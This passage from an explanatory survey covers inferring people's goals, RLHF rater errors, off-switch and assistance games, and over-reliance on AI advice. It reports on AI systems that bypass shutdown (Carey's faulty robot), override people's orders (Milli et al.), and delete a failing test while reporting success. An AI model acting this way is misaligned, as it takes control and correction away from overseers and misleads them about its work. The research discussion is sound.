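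The construction needs the quirk to fall exactly on what she happened to do, which they consider unlikely in practice. They therefore looked for conditions that exclude it. The main one is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes her less inclined to choose it. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate shouldn't send her back to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

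The error in the model measures how far its predicted probabilities are from her real ones in the situations she meets. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the goal.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play got the pad's position wrong. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the players step by step towards their real behaviour.

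This is encouraging, but they built a single imitation of all ten players and then mixed it into the learner's model in growing proportions. Researchers who don't know how people behave can't move a model so directly toward the truth. The theorem also assumes that a perfect model of the person would identify her goal uniquely, so it doesn't address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. It limits the error in the numbers that describe the goal, but Hong and colleagues point out that a small error there can still have large consequences in a new environment.

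The results don't conflict with those of Chan and colleagues. Someone who can't see past four steps is very different from a noisy planner, so if a model treats them as one, the goal it infers can be badly wrong.

### Inferring how far someone thought

A learner could also attribute mistakes to limited thinking instead of noise, as in the chess example. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone who walks to an orange star when both an orange and a blue one are easy to find. In a maze where finding the way to the orange star takes more search, she goes to the blue one, although the orange star is no further away. The noise formula can't explain the change because it depends only on how good each route is, not on how hard it is to find. A person who searches a limited number of steps would behave this way, and a helper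 who knew this would give her a hint about the first turn.

Their method infers the goal and the amount of search together. It assumes that people use a kind of search that can stop at any point and return the best answer so far. One long search therefore yields the answers for every shorter one, so the learner can compare many possible limits by running only the longest search.

In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44% of moves, against 20% for the noise formula, and recovered the walkers' limits almost perfectly, but these walkers searched exactly as the method assumed. With real people, it brought little or no improvement. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the method was 84.0% accurate, against 83.9% for the noise formula, when the researchers grouped players by skill. It was slightly less accurate than the formula when they grouped rounds by difficulty.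 In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a rival method that adjusted how far players relied on their first instincts.

The inferred limits rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as one would expect if they measure how much a player thinks. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every chess player wanted to win, so this part of the study inferred how much people thought, not what they wanted.

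### Where a model of the person could come from

Ho and Griffiths think a forward model should be accurate and carry over to new situations. Expected utility theory can be applied to any situation but often makes wrong predictions. A list of biases describes particular experiments well, but it is hard to know which bias will matter in a new setting. They hope future research on resource rationality will provide both accuracy and generality.

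More data can help too. In a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, researchers had 90 pairs to learn from, and models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later study with about 10,000 pairs, a neural network outperformed every existing theory. A mixture of the classic theories then matched the network with far less data. Choices between gambles are a very narrow part of life, though, and few other kinds of decisions have datasets that large.

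Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about people, so a designer might use one to predict or interpret what a person does. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 9,831 gambling problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

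When GPT-4o and human observers inferred someone's preferences from her choices in 47 cases, their conclusions had a correlation of 0.97. Like the model, people tend to assume that others act more rationally than they actually do. A developer who checks such a system by asking people whether its conclusions look reasonable may miss this error, because those people make it too.

Later studies have mostly examined how language models make their own choices, not how they expect people to choose. Two papers from January 2026 report mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. In a working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often rationally in tasks about beliefs.

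Language models can also make human-like choices for different reasons than people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models a choice between standard and premium products. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat rather than an ordinary, practical choice. One theory is that people do this because they attend more to quality and less to price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both the greater weight on quality and the lower weight on price. A language model that stands in for a person may therefore choose as that person would in one situation but not when prices change.

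### Goals learned from ratings

Reward inference matters most widely today in the training of language models themselves. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in its basic form works like this:

1. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).
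3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The formula in the second step is the noisily rational choice model applied to two options. If 88% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is 2 points higher than B's. Training the reward model this way therefore assumes that raters can see how good both answers are and occasionally choose the worse one by mistake.

Raters with little time don't fit that description. In an invented example, 100 raters compare an accurate but plain answer with a polished one containing a false claim that takes ten minutes to check. Twenty raters check the claim and choose the accurate answer. The other 80 judge by the writing, and 60 of them choose the polished answer. The polished answer wins 60 to 40 and scores 0.4 points higher, even though all 20 raters who checked the claim preferred the accurate one. Hiring 10,000 more raters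 under the same conditions would only make the estimate of that 0.4-point gap more precise.

The three accounts of bounded rationality suggest different remedies. On the heuristics-and-biases view, the raters are making a predictable error, and the developer could warn them about it or correct the scores. On the resource-rationality view, a rater who earns the same for a two-minute judgement as for a ten-minute one is spending her time sensibly when she skips checks, so the developer should pay for checks or make them quicker.

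On the ecological view, judging an answer by its writing is a good rule as long as careful writers are also careful about facts. But when raters rely on this rule, training rewards polish, so the language model can become more polished without becoming more accurate, and good writing is then no longer a reliable sign of accuracy.

When raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or the difference between them may be hard to see. The reward model gives the answers nearly equal scores in both cases. If the developer also recorded how long each rater took and what they looked up, the model would have some way to tell the cases apart.

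More time doesn't help a rater who can't see the relevant facts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who takes a product in flashy packaging because she can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot moves towards the opposite of her true goal. A rater who reads an AI agent's summary of its work, but not the work itself, is in a similar position. If the agent has deleted a failing test and reports that all tests pass, a high rating rewards the report.

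A developer can measure some of the raters' errors by mixing in pairs where the right answer is known, such as pairs with a planted error, and counting how often raters catch it. Like watching a teacher steer to a marked spot, this compares choices with a known goal. The method depends on raters being as careful with the planted pairs as with the rest, and on someone knowing the right answer, so it can't be used for work that no rater can check.

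## How a machine should act with a fallible partner

An AI system that has estimated a person's goals still has to decide when to act on that estimate and when to leave the decision to her. The estimate may be wrong, but so may her judgement. Researchers treat this as a game, meaning a situation where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In most of the games below, which they call assistance games, the machine and the person receive the same payoff, so the difficulty comes from mistakes and missing information rather than conflicting interests.

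### The off-switch game

The best-known case is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to the person it works for. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose, for illustration only, that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise, and that she judges correctly with probability q in either case.

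- Acting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring yields 0.7 × q × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 20 = 13q − 6.

Deferring is better than acting when q is above 7/13, or about 0.54. Someone who is barely more reliable than a coin toss is still worth asking, because the losses she prevents are large.

Suppose the robot has learned more, and the probability of the good outcome is now 0.95. Acting yields 8.5 and deferring yields 10.5q − 1, so deferring is better only when q is above about 0.90. The robot should therefore defer to a person who is right 80% of the time in the first case but not in this one. If the robot is certain that the action is good, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10q, so it should defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

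Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never gains by bypassing a perfectly rational person, and that it gains by deferring to her whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns something about the action's worth from her decision, whereas it would learn nothing from a lightning strike that cut the power. If the person is fallible, whether the robot should defer depends on how uncertain it is. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

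They also considered a noisily rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how sharply her chance of approving rises with the action's value, averaged over the robot's belief about that value, and C is how often she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because her approval depends on the action's value.

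### How uncertain should the machine be?

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. A designer could make the robot defer more by adding uncertainty, but in the simulations this reduced its value, and the reduction was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. In the illustration, a robot that treats a probability of 0.95 as 0.7 will defer to a person who is right 80% of the time, which yields 7.4 on average instead of the 8.5 from acting. The opposite error is worse with these numbers. A robot that treats 0.7 as 0.95 will act and get 1 on average, when deferring would have yielded 4.4.

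The result therefore gives limited protection. As the robot learns, its uncertainty shrinks and so does its reason to defer. That is fine if it has learned the right goal, but if it has become confident in a wrong one, it will bypass the person when she most needs the switch.

The illustration also treats q as fixed, but a person with scarce attention may approve everything without looking when 95% of proposals are good. Deferring to her then yields 8.5, the same as acting, and the off switch makes no difference even though she could press it at any time.

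*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the result: that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational, and that asking her takes no time or effort. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the form of assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used, and corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown.) If the game has more rounds, a robot that is off loses every later chance to learn and act. Questions also take up the time of an overseer who has many decisions to review. In the illustration with a probability of 0.95, even a perfect judge isn't worth asking if the time and effort of a question reduce the payoff by more than 1 point.

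In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot first learns a person's preferences. The person compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and sometimes picks the worse one when the two are close in value. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. This was inevitable because such a robot always behaves as if it were certain. The result matters in practice because many machine-learning models give one number and no measure of how far off it could be.

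### Obedience against autonomy

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar choice, in which a person gives an order at every step and a robot may follow it or do something else. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage as the average extra reward the robot gets compared with always obeying.

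Suppose that a person gives the best order 80% of the time and that each of her other orders is worth 5 points less (invented figures). A robot that always obeys loses an average of 1 point per order. A robot that knows her preferences perfectly avoids this loss by ignoring the bad orders. It follows 80% of her orders (its obedience) and gains an average of 1 point per order over always obeying (its autonomy advantage). This advantage comes only from the orders it ignores, so a robot that obeys every order can't have it.

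Milli and colleagues compared a robot that obeys a person's orders with one that infers her preferences from those orders and acts on them. They proved that if the second robot has a correct model of the person, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. The two do equally well only if she is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the larger the second robot's advantage eventually becomes, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because her orders are poorer evidence.

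All of this assumes that the robot's model of her is right. Milli and colleagues tested two ways it could be wrong. First, the robot could misjudge how noisy her choices are. This does no harm if the robot simply picks the preferences that make her orders most probable. If it assumes twice as much noise, it estimates every preference to be twice as strong, and the best action stays the same. The same isn't guaranteed for a robot that also relies on prior beliefs about her preferences. The result also covers only errors about the amount of noise, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't noisily rational.

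The other error is to leave something the user cares about out of the robot's model. For example, a delivery robot might compare routes only by length and battery use. Its user orders it to take the longer route because the shorter one passes a room where someone is asleep. The robot cannot represent noise, so it treats the order as a mistake and takes the shorter route. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure which features matter to people should therefore include extra ones rather than risk leaving out one that matters.

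Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for whether a robot's model leaves out features that matter to the person giving it orders. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen to obey if that order were all it knew about her preferences. A robot whose model can represent those preferences should agree with nearly any single order. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the model is missing features, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err towards obedience for now.

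### When the error is in the goal itself

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the arguments for both the off-switch game and Milli's robot depend on the assumption that the engineers have made no mistakes. In his example, the safe option is worth 1. The risky option is worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person values, and the two are equally likely. One time in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. Both are more than 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the person orders and whatever it has learned about her. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky option is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average outcome. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is below zero and she would be better off without the robot.

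An off switch doesn't help if the robot uses the same calculation to decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot calculates that it will get 2 or 54 points from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it carries on. If the engineers build in a rule that the robot must stop when told to, she can order the safe option and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. She gets 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will still bypass the point where she can stop it if it can find a way to do so.

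Carey's numbers are invented, but his argument about the purpose of an off switch is strong. People need one when everything else has failed, possibly including the robot's model of what they want. A stop command that relies on one small, checked piece of code is safer than one that relies on the whole model being right. Carey also uses the ten-order test to argue that a system which guards against some modelling errors will still resist correction when it has others.

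A weaker argument for disobedience still holds. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always does what it's told may be unsafe, but that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should reject a refusal in some cases. Milli's robot, by contrast, simply does something else when it disagrees. If the delivery robot had asked her to confirm the longer route, she could have corrected a real slip in a few seconds, and the person in the quiet room would have stayed asleep.

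### When each side knows something different

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removed this assumption but kept the person perfectly rational. In one of its examples, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

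| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The assistant and the person can do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. She agrees to run modern code only if it is version 2.0, so modern code is worth 5/2 on average. The overall average is 7/4. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, because she can now infer from a question that the code is modern.

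Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when she knows only whether hers is a 1 or a 2, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait. When she knows the full version number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but to reach it the assistant must run one type of code without asking. How often a system asks for permission therefore doesn't measure how well it serves the person.

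These plans work only if the person understands what a question means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can happen when she doesn't. Its model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), where an AI agent either acts or asks, and a person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can't override the agent unless it asks.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to make a fast grasp from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth −840 to her on average if the shelf is faulty and +430 if it is sound. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed. If she infers nothing from being asked, she would still let it proceed after a question. Asking would then only subtract 100 points,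 so the robot goes ahead with the grasp without asking, despite detecting the danger.

If both sides instead understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she will stop it when it asks. The gain is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per decision, where 0.5 is the robot's estimate of the chance that she minds accidents this much. This requires no improvement in the robot's sensors or her judgement. But if the robot requested approval for every grasp, she couldn't infer from a question that it had found a fault. Tong also partially analyses repeated rounds, in which she can learn to take the robot's questions seriously from its past questions and the outcomes she sees.

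### Two models of a fallible partner

The operator in Tong's example doesn't reason about the robot's reasoning. Game theorists describe this limitation with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best reply to players below level 2, and so on. Garber and colleagues classify a person who ignores what the assistant's question reveals as level 1, and cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand tended to reason at level 1 or 2. They also found that giving such a person more information can make the outcome worse, which can't happen when both sides play perfectly.

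In a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, both players are noisily rational, and each correctly expects this of the other.

An invented kitchen shows how the two models differ. A robot can pass a plate across a counter or carry it round. Passing is worth 10 to both cooks if the person is waiting at the counter and 0 if she isn't. Carrying is worth 7 wherever she is. Two perfect players would agree on passing. If w is the probability that she waits and r the probability that the robot passes, a quantal response equilibrium is a pair of numbers that satisfies both

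w = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × 10r)) and r = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (10w − 7)))

With β = 0.1, w is about 0.62 and r is about 0.48. Passing the plate to a person who waits 62% of the time is worth 6.2, so a robot that made no mistakes of its own should carry it instead.

In the level-k model, a level-1 robot expects the person to be at the counter half the time, so it carries the plate instead of passing it. A level-1 person expects the robot to pass half the time, so she always waits at the counter. A level-2 robot that expects a level-1 person should therefore pass. A designer has to know which level the person reasons at. Level-k suits first meetings, when neither side has seen the other act. Quantal response equilibrium suits partners with enough experience to know how often the other makes mistakes.

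### Cooking with people

Researchers have tested such partnerships in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup. If they try to step onto the same square, neither moves.

Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained some agents by having them play with copies of themselves or with other agents in training, and others by having them play with a model that imitated human players. The first group did very well when paired with themselves, but much worse than the second group when paired with the human model. The second group also did better with real people, but by a smaller margin. Agents that expect a partner to be optimal, or like themselves, can settle on routines that people neither follow nor understand.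 Carroll and colleagues thought the second group did better because they adapted to what the person was doing.

They got the same result with a planning program, but only when it had an exact copy of the human model it was playing with, which nobody has for a real cook.

Training an agent with a variety of partners makes it less dependent on any one model of a partner. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained on a range of conventions (shared habits, such as which way to walk round the ring) beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner. The evidence is modest because the sample was small and the p-value was 0.045.

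Training partners need to differ in their goals as well as in their skill and habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent whose training partners had all pursued onion soup, the most rewarding kind, ignored what she was doing and added onions to her tomatoes, which made the soups worthless. An agent that stayed out of her way would have been a better partner, even if it understood neither cooking nor her preferences.

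### Staying close to human play

Diplomacy, a board game about war between seven European powers, is a harder test because players need allies whom they may later betray. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they must judge each other's intentions from moves alone. An agent that learns only by playing against copies of itself may become good at a form of the game that people don't play.

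One solution is to search for strong moves but penalise the agent for departing from human habits. In its simplest form, the agent chooses each move with

P(move) ∝ h(move) × exp(value of the move / λ)

Here h(move) is the probability that a program trained to imitate people would make the move, and a larger λ keeps the agent closer to human play. If people make one move 80% of the time and another 20%, and the second is worth 1 point more, the agent picks the second 40% of the time at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 0.2. The formula has the same form as Matějka and McKay's for rational inattention, with human habits in place of the options a person favours before looking.

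*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested this on 226 human games and in matches against the imitation program. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's moves as accurately as the imitation program and scored much higher against it. With λ = 0.001, the agent was even stronger, and it still played more like humans than agents that searched without the penalty did. Staying somewhat close to human play therefore reduced the agent's strength little or not at all.

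Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then trained agents with this method and entered two of them in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both agents had higher average scores than any other player who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a standard measure of skill. The tournament gives better evidence than the cooking studies do that a model of fallible people is useful against real people. However, the agents were trying to win. An agent can use an accurate model of people's mistakes to exploit them or help them, and a Diplomacy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

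### Unfamiliar partners and unknown goals

Work from 2025 addresses two problems that these experiments left open. *CooT* (2025) studies agents that adjust to an unfamiliar partner during play, the ability that Carroll and colleagues credited for their agents' success. In its human study, every participant played with seven different agents in each of three Overcooked kitchens. The agents can therefore be compared directly with the same person as partner, although the task is still a short game with a known score.

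*AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses tasks where the assistant doesn't know the goal. Its test environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with 64 in Chan and colleagues' simulations of biased people. No program can apply Bayes' rule to so many goals one at a time, so the assistant has to approximate, which makes it boundedly rational too. It also has to start helping before it knows what the person wants, and a wrong guess could leave her with work to undo.

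## Whether relying on AI advice is a sensible saving of effort

A person can undo an assistant's wrong guess only if she notices it. Noticing takes time, and nobody can examine every suggestion fully. Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for accepting AI output that should have been rejected, and many explain it as a bias. On the resource-rational view, however, it may be reasonable to accept some wrong advice in order to save time.

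### How long should a check take?

A simple model shows when skipping a check is sensible. (The model and its figures are only an illustration.) An accountant reviews payments that an AI has prepared. The AI makes an error with probability p, and an error that she misses costs L. If she checks for t minutes, she misses an error with probability exp(−t/τ), where τ measures how hard errors are to find. Her time costs c a minute. The average cost of a payment is then

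cost = p · L · exp(−t/τ) + c · t

If τ is 2, two minutes of checking find 63% of errors and two more minutes find another 23%. Each further minute finds less than the one before, so she should stop when the next moment of checking would save only as much as it costs. That happens when (pL/τ) · exp(−t/τ) = c, which gives

t = τ · ln(pL / cτ)

If pL is cτ or less, even the first moment isn't worth it, and the best time is zero.

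Let L be €500 and c be €1. The table shows what she should do as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | AI errors that she accepts | Payments still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8 minutes | 2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 5.1 minutes | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.8 minutes | 40% | 0.4% |
| 0.4% | none | 100% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | none | 100% | 0.1% |

As long as some checking is worthwhile, the share of payments still wrong after review stays at cτ/L, here 0.4%. A better AI saves the accountant time but doesn't reduce this share, because she responds by checking less. Making errors easier to find lowers τ, which does reduce the share. If τ were 1 instead of 2, it would be 0.2%.

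The third column is what most experiments report as over-reliance. It rises from 2% to 100%, although she makes the best possible choice in every row. A high rate of over-reliance therefore does not by itself show that people are reasoning badly.

The result changes if the accountant doesn't bear the loss herself. Suppose her employer pays for mistakes and she feels only a tenth of the loss. When the AI's error rate is 5%, the checking time that is best for her falls from five minutes to 27 seconds, and 4% of payments end up wrong. Her employer then loses an average of €20 per payment to missed errors instead of €2. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets can similarly make it rational for public officials to defer to AI.

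She could also be wrong about p. Not checking at all is the right choice if the AI errs 0.4% of the time. But if she believes that is the rate and the true rate is 5%, she won't check, and each payment will cost €25 on average instead of about €7.

Researchers can test whether someone skips checks to save effort or because she trusts the AI too much. If she is saving effort, she should check more when checking gets easier or mistakes become more serious, and she should reject wrong advice once she has checked it. Someone who trusts the AI too much may accept wrong advice even after reaching the right answer herself.

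### Easier checks and higher rewards

Early experiments mostly found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance on AI, although designers had hoped they would help readers spot a bad answer by the bad reasoning behind it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that these explanations took about as much effort to check as the task itself. For instance, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of the AI's estimates for each ingredient, since she would have to guess those too.

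Five studies with 731 people in total tested this idea. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the highlighted line could catch the mistake.

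Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers from the AI in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, though the researchers had expected an effect in the medium ones. It did reduce over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. People over-relied more with a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to trace, than with the highlighted route, and about as much as with no explanation.

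Vasconcelos and colleagues also had the same people solve some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. People accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when the bonus was higher. In the last study, people chose between a larger payment without an explanation and a smaller one with it. They gave up more money for an explanation that highlighted the route when the mazes were harder, and they gave up more for it than for a written explanation.

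This is good evidence that over-reliance is partly a way of saving effort, since a fixed habit of deferring wouldn't weaken when the pay rises. However, the studies tested only the direction of each effect. In the accountant's model, raising L fiftyfold cuts missed errors to a fiftieth, provided some checking was already worthwhile. Nobody tested whether people adjust that precisely, and in the experiments with coloured balls they adjusted much less than the standard formula implies.

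Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because a complete route either passes through a wall or doesn't. When a tool highlights the part of a head scan that influenced its diagnosis, the radiologist knows where to look but can't tell from the highlight whether the diagnosis is right. In one maze condition, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero among the 15 people who saw it. This shows that people reject advice they know to be wrong, but an AI that could mark its own errors this way would have little need for a reviewer.

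### Making people think first

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a quick judgement so that the person has to reason about the case before accepting advice. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table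 shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of people who accepted its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. But people who had never seen the AI still did much better on those questions, and forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people less likely to accept correct suggestions.

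A participant who accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, far more often than participants did in any design. They therefore accepted too much wrong advice and rejected too much right advice. Cognitive forcing made them more sceptical but no better overall at telling right advice from wrong.

The reduction in over-reliance fits the effort explanation. Apart from a $3 prize for the best performer in each batch, participants earned nothing extra for being accurate, so they had little reason to examine each suggestion. Forcing removes much of the advantage of accepting quickly, because someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway may as well use the time to think.

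People seem to dislike cognitive forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues report that participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. In the direct comparison, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the differences in trust and preference were too small to be conclusive. People who enjoy mental effort gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11%, while the rise for everyone else, from 3% to 6%, could have been due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the approach to AI-assisted writing and warns that too much disruption can overload people, make their work worse or reduce their trust.

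### An AI that gets worse

Forcing did not help in a more recent experiment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half listened and gave their own answer, which they could revise after seeing the recommendation. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

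Physicians' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Their answers before seeing the recommendation were about as accurate throughout, so the recordings weren't getting harder. From the second block on, physicians did worse with the AI than without it. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and no difference between the groups over the whole experiment, this doesn't show that answering first is harmful, but answering first clearly didn't protect physicians from the decline.

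Saving effort can't explain why a physician would drop a correct answer that she has already worked out. Her belief about the AI can. Suppose that she is right 80% of the time on her own, thinks the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, one of them must be right. The odds that it is the AI are

(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80) = 6 to 1

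If she believes the 96% figure, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever they disagree, however carefully she listened. Forming her own opinion first doesn't give her a reason to prefer it.

She could have noticed that something was wrong. On the same assumptions, she and the AI should disagree on about 22% of recordings. In the last block they would disagree whenever she was right, or about 80% of the time. If the AI were 96% accurate, eight or more disagreements would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 sets of ten recordings. But she couldn't tell from the disagreements alone which of them was failing. The physicians seem to have doubted both. On five-point scales, their trust in the AI and their confidence in their final answers each fell by about 0.4. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, although these were no less accurate than before.

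Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned the decline in reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. This is the clearest case of misplaced trust among these experiments, though the researchers encouraged that trust by quoting the 96%. A hospital that passes on a vendor's test results would encourage it in the same way. The experiment was a limited model of a clinic because the decline was steep and always came in the same order. In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

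### Automation bias and the AI label

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and ignore information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 commentary, gives a medical example in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly showed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

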